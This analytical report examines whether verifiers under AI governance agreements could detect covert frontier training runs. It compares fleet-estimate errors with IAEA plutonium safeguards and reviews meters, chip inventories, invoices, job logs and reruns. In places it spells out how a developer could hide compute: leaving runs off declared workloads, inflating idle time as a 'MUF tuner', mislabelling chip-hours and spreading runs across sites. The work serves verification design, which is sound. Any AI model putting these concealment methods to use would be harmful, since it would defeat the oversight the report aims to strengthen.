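| Case | H100-years | H100e for 90 days | IT power | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning, one-fifth of Beam's pretraining time | 180 | 750 | 1 MW | $3 million |
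| Reinforcement learning, as for Beam | 2,000 | 8,100 | 12 MW | $35 million |
| The same with 450 billion active parameters | 38,000 | 156,000 | 230 MW | $670 million |
| Full run, 10²⁵ operations | 800 | 3,250 | 5 MW | $14 million |
| Full run, 10²⁶ operations | 8,000 | 32,500 | 47 MW | $140 million |
| Full run, 3 × 10²⁶ operations | 24,000 | 97,500 | 140 MW | $420 million |
| Full run, 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations | 120,000 | 490,000 | 710 MW | $2.1 billion |
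| Program, Plan A's covert-project branch | 120,000 | 500,000 | 560 MW | $2.2 billion |
| Program, half of OpenAI's fleet | 215,000 | 870,000 | 980 MW | $3.8 billion |
| Program, Plan A's median | 370,000 | 1.5 million | 1,680 MW | $6.5 billion |

### Why the requirement falls

All of these numbers describe current training methods. As methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability.

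Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. To do this, they first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their statistical model assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts a score from the difference between the two. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

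That rate is quite uncertain. One number can't fully describe a model's abilities, and the researchers found that some developers' models were better at coding, and others at tasks with images, than their overall capability would predict. Even the simpler trend in frontier capability has a 95% interval of about 20% on each side. Estimating efficiency also requires each model's training compute, which commercial developers rarely disclose. If outsiders have been overestimating the compute of recent models, as Anthropic says they have for Claude, efficiency has improved faster than estimated. The estimate also depends on the starting point, because if the first model to reach some capability used far more compute than it needed, its successors will look unusually efficient.

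The next table starts from the reference run and shows three possible rates. Three and ten are round numbers on either side of the published estimate.

| Yearly efficiency gain | H100s for 90 days, after one year | After two years | Time for a tenfold drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 10,800 | 3,600 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 5,400 | 900 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 3,250 | 325 | 12 months |

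After two years, the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of 11. This uncertainty is larger than any in estimating the size of a fleet.

A covert developer benefits from new methods only if it learns them. Under Plan A it would, because all AI research is public. If leading developers kept their methods secret, the compute requirement would fall more slowly for everyone else.

The decline also applies only to a fixed capability. The compute needed to keep up with the leading developers can rise even as the amount needed to match last year's models falls sharply. A verifier worried about a particular dangerous ability therefore has to look for smaller and smaller clusters, while one worried about a secret rival can keep looking for large ones.

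### The dispute over Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's disclosure set off an argument about whether compute limits still work.

On LessWrong, backslashN called it very bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying compute. On this reading, Plan A can make research public because governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. If a frontier model needs far fewer chips than people thought, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough, or may soon be. Another commenter concluded that frontier models take less compute than expected and that better algorithms are easier to find. Both would help a covert project, so a pause could not last as long.

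Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the methods that became available later in 2026 are three times as efficient, matching Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

The reply is consistent with the disclosure, but it implies only a short delay. If Fable 5 did take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the compute needed for the same capability fell sixfold each year, it would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little under two years. If it fell threefold each year, that would take about three years.

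Plan A does not assume that a covert project would be unable to train a frontier model, so the case against it is also weaker than it looks. At the reference efficiency, 1.5 million H100e could complete about 190 runs of 10²⁶ operations in a year, and 500,000 could complete about 60. In the scenario, the project is held back because it has so little compute for research compared with everyone else. The disclosure weakens that argument only to the extent that progress depends less on experiments than Plan A assumes, and Anthropic still describes compute as central to research.

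The disclosure is more damaging for a limit on individual runs. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ to define the models they cover.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the company had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because it trains more efficiently.

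Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would cover roughly twice as many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ (both 90% intervals). If forecasters also overestimated the compute of other developers' models, both counts are too high.

A reporting rule doesn't catch developers that don't report, so to enforce the same limit against a covert run, a verifier would have to detect 3,250 H100s running for 90 days, or about 800 running for a year. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, then in about 15 months a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to match a run that takes 10²⁶ today, so a fixed threshold would soon need lowering again.

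## Comparing the error with a covert run

Suppose a verifier estimates a developer's fleet, subtracts the declared workloads and is left with 300,000 H100e. The developer replies that the estimate is too high. The verifier needs a rule, preferably set in advance, for when that reply is no longer believable.

Any such rule can fail in two ways. In a false alarm, the verifier accuses an honest developer because the estimate happened to be too high. In a missed detection, the developer is hiding a run and the verifier attributes the gap to error. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, so reducing both requires reducing the error.

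### The 3.29 rule

This comparison assumes that the error in the difference between estimated and declared compute follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the developer is honest, the difference is centered on zero and exceeds 1.645σ only 5% of the time. A verifier who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate therefore raises the alarm when the difference exceeds 1.645σ.

If the developer is hiding some compute, the curve is centered on the hidden amount instead. An amount of exactly 1.645σ triggers the alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to push the difference below the threshold as above it. To be caught 95% of the time, the hidden amount has to be another 1.645σ above the threshold:

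smallest detectable diversion = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

The smallest diversion that a published estimate can reliably reveal is about as large as the full width of its 90% interval. If the interval is 1 million chips wide, the smallest such diversion is about 1 million chips.

The rule comes from the measurement of radioactivity. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* describes how the chemist Lloyd Currie compared eight common definitions of a "detection limit" in 1968 and found that they differed by a factor of nearly 1,000 for the same simple measurement. Currie replaced them with separate limits for deciding that something is there (1.64σ), detecting it reliably (3.29σ) and measuring its size to within about 10% (10σ).

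A 5% false-alarm rate is fairly high if the verifier repeats the test. Checking five honest developers every quarter would produce one false alarm a year on average. Lowering the rate to 1% raises the smallest detectable diversion from 3.29σ to 3.97σ.

### What the OpenAI estimates could reveal

The power-based estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. The smallest detectable diversion is the full width of that interval, 940,000 H100e, which is 54% of the estimated fleet. Combining the power and spending estimates reduces the standard deviation to about 231,000 H100e and the smallest detectable diversion to 760,000, or 45% of a fleet of 1.70 million.

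A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 8,000 H100-years at the reference efficiency. So 470,000 H100e working for a year could complete 59 such runs, and 760,000 could complete 95.

To detect a single run spread over a year, the verifier would have to notice 8,000 missing chips out of 1.70 million, or 0.47%. That requires a standard error of 0.14% of the fleet (0.47% divided by 3.29). The merged estimate's standard error is 13.6%, which is 95 times too large.

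The next table repeats the calculation for other projects. It assumes that OpenAI's fleet stayed at 1.70 million H100e, that its declaration was exact, and that the verifier raised the alarm at 380,000 unexplained H100e (1.645σ), a threshold an honest developer would cross 5% of the time. The last column applies if the developer does all the work within 90 days and the verifier happens to compare totals for the same 90 days.

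| Hidden project | H100e, spread over a year | Standard error needed | Chance of an alarm | Chance if done in 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full run, 10²⁵ operations | 800 | 0.014% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, as for Beam | 2,000 | 0.036% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Full run, 10²⁶ operations | 8,000 | 0.14% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Full run, 3 × 10²⁶ operations | 24,000 | 0.43% | 6.2% | 11% |
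| Reinforcement learning, 450 billion active parameters | 38,000 | 0.68% | 6.9% | 17% |
| Full run, 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations | 120,000 | 2.1% | 13% | 68% |
| Program, Plan A's covert-project branch | 500,000 | 8.9% | 70% | Same |
| Program, half of OpenAI's fleet | 870,000 | 16% | 98% | Same |

The test is close to useless for detecting most single runs. A developer hiding a run of 10²⁶ operations is barely more likely to trigger the alarm than one hiding nothing. If the verifier initially saw a 10% chance that the developer had hidden such a run, carried out over 90 days, an alarm would raise that to about 13%, and no alarm would leave it just under 10%.

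Moving the threshold doesn't help. If a verifier investigated every developer whose estimated compute exceeded its declared compute by any amount, it would investigate half of all honest developers and still miss the 90-day run 44% of the time.

The test is much more informative about a program that uses half the fleet. If the chance of such a program is again 10% before the test, an alarm would raise it to 69% and no alarm would lower it to about 0.2%. So outside estimates can come close to ruling out a hidden program that large, provided the evidence covers the chips it uses. But they would give only a rough idea of a detected program's size. By Currie's 10σ limit, measuring the size to within 10% would require a program of 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI's whole fleet.

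These numbers treat the error as a fixed number of chips, but the errors in a fleet estimate are really ratios. On a log scale, the rule becomes:

true total ÷ declared total = (error factor)²

With the merged error factor of 1.25, the true fleet has to be 1.56 times the declared one. OpenAI would have to be hiding about 610,000 H100e if the true fleet is 1.70 million, or about 960,000 if the declared fleet is 1.70 million. The 760,000 from the simpler calculation is between the two, and the conclusions about single runs do not change.

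The 5% false-alarm rate also holds only if the 90% interval is well calibrated. If analysts' 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time and miss equally often on each side, an honest developer would trigger the alarm 15% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the power-based estimate relies on the developer's own figure, the 1.9 GW that OpenAI published. A company that wanted to hide a data center could leave it out of both the published gigawatts and the declared workloads, and the difference between estimated and declared compute would stay at zero. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared work in known data centers and hidden data centers as separate verification problems. Subtracting declared from estimated compute can help find hidden data centers only if the estimate uses evidence the developer doesn't control, such as suppliers' sales records.

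### Error in the declared figure

The calculations so far assume that the declared figure is exact. If it has an independent error, the two errors combine in quadrature. When they are equal, σ grows by a factor of 1.41. The alarm threshold rises from 1.64 to 2.33 times the error in one figure, and the smallest detectable diversion rises from 3.29 to 4.65 times. NIST lists both versions, the first for a well-known background level and the second for paired measurements. For OpenAI, the paired version gives a smallest detectable diversion of 1.07 million H100e, or 63% of the fleet.

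The size of the declaration's error depends on what the developer declares. A company can probably count its own chip-hours quite accurately, in which case the 3.29 rule is close enough. If it declares only the operations in each run, the verifier also has to guess number formats, idle time and MFU. The combined error factor for OpenAI's operations was 2.61, and its square is 6.8, so the company's true total would have to be nearly seven times its declared total before the verifier could reliably notice the difference.

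For the end of 2024, the difference between the power and spending estimates had an error of 34%. If OpenAI had declared the power-based figure and the verifier had checked it against the spending model, the verifier would have caught an understatement 95% of the time only if OpenAI had about three times as many chips as it declared.

Differences in definition are harder to handle because they always bias the comparison in the same direction. If the verifier counted the chips that run partner-hosted models and OpenAI did not, then under Epoch AI's range of 10 to 25%, 170,000 to 425,000 H100e would look unexplained even with nothing hidden. At the upper end, an honest OpenAI would trigger the alarm 58% of the time. The two sides can avoid this by agreeing on a definition beforehand, which is far easier than reducing the measurement error.

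### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, checks that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. Its inspectors examine each plant's accounts for a period and calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = starting inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

At nuclear plants that handle material in bulk, such as powders and liquids, material unaccounted for (MUF) is rarely zero even if nobody has taken anything. Measurements are imprecise, and some material sticks to equipment or ends up in waste that is hard to measure. The IAEA therefore compares MUF with its standard deviation, just as a compute verifier would compare unexplained chips with σ.

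In nuclear safeguards, the counterpart of a covert run is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. According to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), the agency's outside advisers recommended a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms below 5%.

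In 1990 Marvin Miller, a researcher at MIT, pointed out that large plants could not meet this goal. Lyman (2005) goes through the analysis in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Miller's example was the Rokkasho plant in Japan, designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year. The standard uncertainty for such plants was 1%. With one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss under the 3.29 rule was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

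These figures imply that about 7,500 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. One standard deviation of ordinary error would therefore be about 75 kg, enough for nine bombs.

| | Plutonium at Rokkasho | OpenAI and one run of 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total in a year | About 7,500 kg | 1.70 million H100-years |
| Amount of concern | 8 kg | 8,000 H100-years |
| Amount of concern as a share of the total | 0.11% | 0.47% |
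| Standard error | 1% | 13.6% |
| Smallest detectable diversion | 246 kg | 760,000 H100-years |
| Smallest detectable diversion ÷ amount of concern | 31 | 95 |

A covert run is a larger share of a developer's total compute than a bomb's worth of plutonium is of the total plutonium, but the compute estimate is almost 14 times less precise. Together, these differences leave the compute verifier about three times worse off than the nuclear inspectors were. The IAEA expects errors of 4% for stores of scrap, which is unusually hard to measure, and 25% for stores of waste. The error in outside estimates of OpenAI's fleet is somewhere between those two figures.

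Miller also considered taking inventories more often. In one week, only about 144 kg would pass through Rokkasho, so by the same formula the smallest detectable loss would be 4.7 kg, less than a significant quantity. But a full inventory takes about a week, so the plant would have no time left to operate. Weekly checks would also be much less likely to catch someone who takes 150 grams a week for a year than someone who takes 8 kg at once. The last two columns of the OpenAI table show the same problem for compute, since a developer that isn't in a hurry can spread a run over a longer period.

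### The IAEA's response

The IAEA did not solve the measurement problem. It first adopted a looser target, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurements at a given plant could detect. It had dropped the target from its criteria by 1991. Lyman notes that some people saw the removal as an attempt to tighten standards, but that it could equally have been a way to conceal how little the accounts could detect. Miller gave 1% as the expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing in 1990, and the IAEA still gives the same figure in its 2022 glossary.

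The agency also came to rely more on other evidence. Kuperman and colleagues describe seals on plutonium tanks and cameras over fuel pools, which can reveal that someone removed material even when the accounts can't. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more access so they can look for undeclared sites. If they conclude that a country has none, the agency can reduce some of its checks at declared plants. It reasons that a country needs somewhere to process stolen material, so theft from declared plants is less worrying if there are no secret ones.

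Kuperman and colleagues object that this approach depends on finding every secret plant and on nobody sending material to another country for processing. They would keep the new inspections but not accept weaker accounting in return.

Experience suggests that large discrepancies usually have dull explanations, but inspectors can take years to establish them. By 1994, a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator said it was stuck inside the equipment. The instruments for measuring plutonium inside the equipment had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg, so even if the operator was right, the IAEA couldn't rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. The operator eventually spent $100 million on removing and cleaning the old equipment and installing new equipment, which brought the unaccounted-for amount below 10 kg in 1996.

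Accounting can also reveal a real loss. In 2005, staff responsible for nuclear accounts at the British reprocessing plant Thorp noticed an odd difference between expected and measured material. A pipe had been leaking for eight months, and about 190 kg of plutonium had escaped from it. Several safety indicators that might have caught the leak earlier had been malfunctioning. This supports keeping crude accounts, though a verifier who needs to stop a 90-day training run can't wait that long for the first sign of trouble.

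The IAEA was cautious partly because of false alarms. Kuperman and colleagues warn that false alarms interrupt work, and that operators who see too many start ignoring alarms or switch the detectors off. Lyman argued in 2005 that people had accepted more false alarms in airport security after the September 11 attacks and should do so for plutonium too. That argument is weaker for compute estimates, because a verifier looking for one run of 10²⁶ operations gains almost nothing from lowering the alarm threshold, whereas an airport scanner can catch more weapons if it stops more passengers.

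### Where the comparison fails

The most helpful difference is that chips can be counted. The IAEA distinguishes bulk material from separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. MUF should be zero for these items, and any other result calls for an investigation. Outsiders who divide gigawatts by watts per chip treat a fleet as bulk material. A verifier with access to the site could count the chips individually, which would remove most of the 13.6% error. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special hardware.

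An exact chip count would still not show how the chips were used. A developer can use chips for a covert run and then return them to declared work, so a later inventory would find every chip in place. The operator at Tokai could take the equipment apart two years later and measure the plutonium again, because the material still existed. Last year's chip-hours can't be measured again, so if the developer did not keep reliable records at the time, the verifier may never be able to resolve a discrepancy.

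Methods of concealing nuclear material have fairly close parallels in compute accounting. In what the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF", someone takes material, leaves the records accurate and hopes that inspectors will blame the gap on measurement error. A developer would do the same by leaving a run off its list of workloads. The agency also watches for "MUF tuners", which are entries such as waste and losses that an operator can adjust to make a gap disappear. A developer could use idle time, failed jobs and low MFU in the same way. In Beam's pretraining, for example, interruptions took up 23% of the time. A developer that falsely claimed a similar loss on a fleet of 1.70 million H100e could explain away nearly 400,000 of them, more than the alarm threshold.

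The significant quantity is also much better defined than the compute needed for a covert run. Nuclear inspectors have used 8 kg of plutonium for decades. A compute verifier has to choose a figure somewhere between 800 and several hundred thousand H100-years, depending on what the developer might be trying to do, and the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling.

### Growing fleets and shrinking runs

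The number of runs that fit inside the error can be written as:

runs within the error = 3.29 × relative error × fleet ÷ compute per run

If the relative error stays the same, the size of the covert run it could hide grows with the fleet and with training efficiency. Fleet growth does little to reduce the relative error, because it mainly reduces the error from rounding in published gigawatt figures, which is already small.

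At the end of 2024, the merged estimate for OpenAI was about 412,000 H100e, and the smallest detectable diversion was about 200,000 H100e, enough for 25 runs of 10²⁶ operations. A year later, the smallest detectable diversion was enough for 95. If training efficiency improved sixfold during 2025, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, then matching the capability of a 10²⁶-operation run from the end of 2025 would have taken six times as much compute a year earlier, and the 2024 diversion would have been enough for only about four such runs.

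OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. The table projects the number of undetected runs under three sets of assumptions, keeping the relative error at 13.6%. In the last two rows, "run" means the amount of training that gives the same capability as 10²⁶ operations did at the end of 2025.

| Change each year | End of 2025 | One year later | Two years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
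| Fleet triples, run stays at 10²⁶ operations | 95 | 285 | 860 |
| Fleet doubles, run needs a third as much compute | 95 | 570 | 3,400 |
| Fleet triples, run needs a sixth as much compute | 95 | 1,700 | 31,000 |

In the last row, the standard error needed to detect one run drops from 0.14% of the fleet to 0.008% after one year and 0.0004% after two. The IAEA's expected error for plutonium reprocessing has not improved in over thirty years, so expecting outside estimates of compute to improve 18-fold every year would be optimistic. Neither growth rate is certain to continue, but even in the first row, which assumes no efficiency gains, the verifier needs a smaller error each year.

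A secret research program whose size has to keep up with the leading developers doesn't get easier to hide as their fleets grow. A program half the size of OpenAI's fleet would stay above the smallest detectable diversion, because both are fixed shares of the fleet. A program of a fixed size does get easier to hide. If OpenAI's fleet tripled to 5.1 million H100e, the chance that a hidden program of 500,000 H100e would trigger the alarm would fall from 70% to 18%. Whether that program would still be dangerous depends on how much it could achieve with about a tenth of the fleet.

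## What meters, inventories and inspections do to the error

Outside estimates of OpenAI's fleet have a standard error of about 14%, which is 95 times too large to reveal one hidden run of 10²⁶ operations. Analysts can't close that gap by guessing better, but they only have to guess because they lack records that the developer or its suppliers already keep or could start keeping.

| Source of error | Size in outside estimates | Access that removes it | What can still go wrong |
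| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number and models of chips | Factor of 1.32 (OpenAI, from power) | Inventory by serial number | Unregistered chips, or chips that move between visits |
| Cooling and other loads | PUE of 1.1–1.7, IT overhead of 1.00–1.35 | Meters at the racks | Hidden cables and unmetered generators |
| Price per chip-hour | Factor of 1.29 (Anthropic, 2024) | Invoices | Forged or missing invoices |
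| Laboratory's share of its parent's chips | Factor of 1.45 (DeepMind) | Job logs | False entries |
| Idle time | 60–95% of chip-hours busy | Job logs | Jobs that do nothing |

For OpenAI, an inventory would help most. If a verifier confirmed the company's electrical total and whether it includes cooling, the error factor of the power-based estimate would fall from 1.32 to roughly 1.25. Learning how much of that power goes to AI servers would lower it to about 1.18. The remaining error comes from not knowing which chips the servers contain. An inventory listing serial numbers would settle that and make the power figures unnecessary for counting chips.

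An inventory would reduce the error less for DeepMind. Google's chips stay in the same buildings whether they are running DeepMind's work or the search engine, so a verifier would also need records of which jobs ran where.

### Counting chips by serial number

Scher and Thiergart propose that owners register every AI chip and its location, and that inspectors then look for a random sample of the registered chips. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their report, inspectors could start counting almost immediately with current technology.

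Inspectors can check an inventory by sampling a small share of the chips. If they pick 300 at random at a site with 20,000 registered chips and find them all, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are missing. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes a sample of about 2,800 chips.

This only tests whether registered chips are present. To find unregistered ones, inspectors have to pick racks in the building and look up their chips in the register. They also need to know they have seen the whole building. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the IAEA, whose inspectors check a nuclear plant's design, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes.

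Cameras and guarded entrances would have to show that nobody is moving chips between inspections. The first inventory may be the hardest part, because Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of the millions of AI chips already in use.

### Meters

Good electricity meters are far more accurate than anything in an outside estimate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a calibrated meter on a server with four H100s that is accurate to within 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. Each of its inputs was set to 16 amps and 250 volts, a range of 4 kW, so a 1 kW reading could be wrong by about 2.3 W, or 0.23%.

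The sensors built into chips are less reliable. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs, compared built-in sensors with an external meter, and proposed a standard procedure for getting accurate readings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) allowed for an error of 5% in the energy counter of an Nvidia A100. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter, so they used one for the power readings of much older chips. The developer also controls the built-in sensors, which alone justifies a verifier bringing its own.

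Where the meter goes affects both the cost and the error. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but their readings include cooling and everything else in the building. Metering each chip would avoid that problem, but could require server redesigns and millions of new devices. Rack-level meters are a compromise, and a site with 20,000 GB200s in racks of 72 would need about 280 of them. Inspectors would still have to look for cables and generators that bypass the meters, and could compare the readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

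An accurate power reading still doesn't give an accurate number of busy chips. Consider a site with 20,000 H100s in 2,500 servers. In the data that Newkirk and colleagues used, an idle server drew 1.8 kW, and their model predicts 7.3 kW for a large training run. If the servers average 6.2 kW over a month, the share of time they were busy is:

(6.2 − 1.8) ÷ (7.3 − 1.8) = 80%

But two of the language-model runs in the same data averaged 6.8 and 7.8 kW per server. With those figures, the busy share would be 88% or 73%, a difference of about 3,000 chips even with a perfect meter.

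### Invoices and job logs

Cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour, so an invoice can show how many chip-hours a developer bought, without dividing spending by a guessed price. Monthly invoices would also show how spending grew during the year. Together, the chip-hour counts and monthly figures would remove nearly all of the error in the spending-based estimate for OpenAI.

Cloud invoices cover only rented chips, and customers often pay for reserved chips whether or not they use them. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to other checks because a company can forge documents. Forgery would be harder if the verifier could compare the customer's invoices with the cloud company's own accounts.

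Job logs record what ran on which chips and for how long, so they can replace guesses about idle time and a laboratory's share of its parent's fleet. Scher and Thiergart propose that the log of a training run also include the data, settings and saved copies of the model that someone else would need to repeat the run. The weakness of logs is that the developer writes them, and a log would have listed the do-nothing jobs at Ai2 as ordinary work.

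### Three ways to do compute accounting

An appendix to the report by Baker and colleagues describes three ways to compare a data center's total compute with its declared work.

One approach is to make the comparison in chip-hours, assuming a deliberately high MFU. The verifier could count the chip-hours with electricity meters on the equipment that distributes power to each server.

Another is to measure the total in operations, using the chips' power draw:

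total operations = sum over time of (energy used × operations per unit of energy)

operations accounted for = declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

The ratio of HFU (hardware FLOP utilization) to MFU matters because chips use energy for repeated operations too. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier who assumes a ratio of 1 would find a third of the chips' operations unexplained, although the developer was honest. If the verifier allows for a ratio of 1.5 instead, a developer that repeats no operations could declare the same run and hide another 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

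Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing on a ratio in advance and forbidding developers to exceed it. A ratio of 1 would make training considerably less efficient but have little effect on inference, which normally involves no repeated work. They also warn that a verifier can't make the cautious assumption in both methods for the same training run, because the highest MFU in training usually involves some repeated work, which a ratio of 1 rules out.

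In the remaining option, the verifier works out what pattern of power use or network traffic a declared job should produce and counts the chip-hours that match, without estimating operations. The verifier has to confirm separately that the declared job is real.

### From energy to operations

The weak point of the power-based method is the number of operations per unit of energy. Kimpson and colleagues measured how much this number varies by running large matrix multiplications on an A100 and changing one thing at a time.

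| What changes | Most expensive ÷ cheapest operation |
| --- | --- |
| Number format (32-bit to 8-bit) | 13.5 |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 |
| Where on the chip the numbers come from | 1.04 |
| Voltage and clock speed | About 1.5 (assumed) |

A chip uses energy when its transistors switch. Processing longer numbers uses more circuitry, and some values make more transistors switch than others. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes little energy. The energy of each switch also rises with the square of the voltage, which chips adjust along with their clock speed. The researchers could not control the clock, so they calculated the last figure by assuming that voltage varies by 10% in either direction.

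Memory traffic made little difference in this test because the chip used each number many times after fetching it. Fetching data from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip, so memory traffic could matter much more for other workloads. Generating text for a few users at a time, for example, probably takes much more energy per operation.

At the measured rates, one kilowatt-hour would power anywhere from 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a ratio of about 25. If the verifier knows that all the work used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.6 × 10¹⁸ and 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a ratio of 2. Learning the number format would therefore reduce the error far more than a better meter would.

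Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing. In their worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to everything the chip could have done in the declared format. The limit drops to a small fraction of capacity if the verifier can also repeat the declared work and knows the conditions under which it ran. Their results come from A100s, and their worst case assumes that everything favors the cheater at once, which may not be possible in practice.

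Baker and colleagues had already suggested that a meter might only produce a list of possibilities, such as one number of operations if the chips were training and another if they were serving users. The developer would then show the results of one of them. In their example of how this can go wrong, one server could have done either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another could have done either 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer that shows 100 units of each job has accounted for both servers, but could have done 200 of each. To prevent this, the verifier would have to insist that the declared jobs use the servers efficiently.

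### One site and fifty sites

Suppose a verifier measures a year of chip-hours at a site with 20,000 H100s. A standard error of 1% is 200 H100-years, 5% is 1,000 and 10% is 2,000. If the declaration is exact, the smallest diversion the verifier can reliably detect is 3.29 times the standard error. The table gives that diversion for one site and for a developer with 50 such sites, or 1 million chips.

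| Standard error at each site | One site (H100-years) | 50 sites, random errors | 50 sites, systematic errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 660 | 4,700 | 33,000 |
| 5% | 3,300 | 23,000 | 165,000 |
| 10% | 6,600 | 47,000 | 329,000 |

The reference run of 10²⁶ operations (8,000 H100-years) would use 40% of the single site's capacity for a year. Even with an error of 10%, the verifier would almost certainly notice it. Across 50 sites, the verifier could reliably detect the same run only if the error at each site were close to 1% and random.

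Over 50 sites, the total error grows about sevenfold (the square root of 50) if the errors are random and fiftyfold if they are systematic, for example because all the meters came from one badly calibrated batch. If each site has a random error of 1%, the verifier would have to keep the shared error below about 0.2% to detect the run. The calibrated meter described above is roughly that accurate, but the conversion from power to busy chips is far less accurate.

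Adding up the sites also loses information about each one. A verifier who tests each site separately can catch a run done entirely at one site, but the alarm threshold has to be higher, because 50 tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms on average. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site and a standard error of 10%, the verifier would still catch the run about 82% of the time.

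If the developer divides the run equally among the sites, it has to hide only 160 H100-years at each one, or 0.8% of that site's capacity. Site-by-site tests are then nearly useless. Testing the total works better, but with random errors of 5% it would detect the run only about 30% of the time. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, so a verifier should plan for this case.

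### Comparing a site with its own past

Some systematic errors mostly cancel when a verifier looks at changes instead of levels. Suppose a site has 15,000 busy chips, but the verifier's figure for power per chip is too low, so every count comes out 5% too high. The verifier counts 15,750 chips in both January and February. In March the developer quietly puts another 1,000 chips to work, and the count rises to 16,800. The measured increase of 1,050 is off by only 50, while the total is off by 800.

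If the monthly counts also have a random error of 1%, comparing one month with the declaration would reliably reveal as few as about 2,500 extra chips. Comparing two months with each other would reveal as few as about 700. The verifier would check the measured change between months against the change the developer declared, because honest workloads also rise and fall.

Anything already hidden in the first month also cancels out, so the verifier needs a starting period that it has checked some other way, perhaps with inspectors on site. It also has to start again when something changes the error, such as a new chip model or a different kind of workload. A whole fleet that grows by 10% a month has no stable past to compare with, so the method is better suited to individual buildings that are already full.

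### What a perfect count leaves open

Suppose the verifier knows exactly how many chips a site has and how many hours each one was busy. The developer declares that all 20,000 chips spent the year serving users, when 40% of the chip-hours went to a covert run. Accounting can reveal missing hours, but here the measured and declared totals match exactly, so the verifier has to check what the chips computed to detect the false label.

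A verifier can check a developer's account of its computing by repeating parts of the work. The developer hands over the data and saved copies of its models, and a data center that both sides trust reruns randomly chosen segments to see whether the results match. If 40% of the site's chip-hours are falsely labeled, six random segments would include at least one false label 95% of the time. For the same chance of finding a run of 8,000 H100-years in a fleet of 1.70 million H100e, the verifier would need about 640 segments. These figures optimistically assume that rerunning a segment always exposes a false description. Even so, this seems far more achievable than measuring the fleet's total to within 0.14%.

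An honest developer's results may also differ slightly when someone repeats the computation, because chips round numbers and can add them in a different order. Baker and colleagues think developers can eliminate these differences in inference with little overhead. In some training experiments, the differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. They are more concerned that a developer might design code or data to fake the expected results.

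Sensors could monitor the chips between these checks. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the supply of one H200 and recorded only declared work (inference and idle time). Software fitted to those recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training, including attempts to disguise it. When run continuously, the software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

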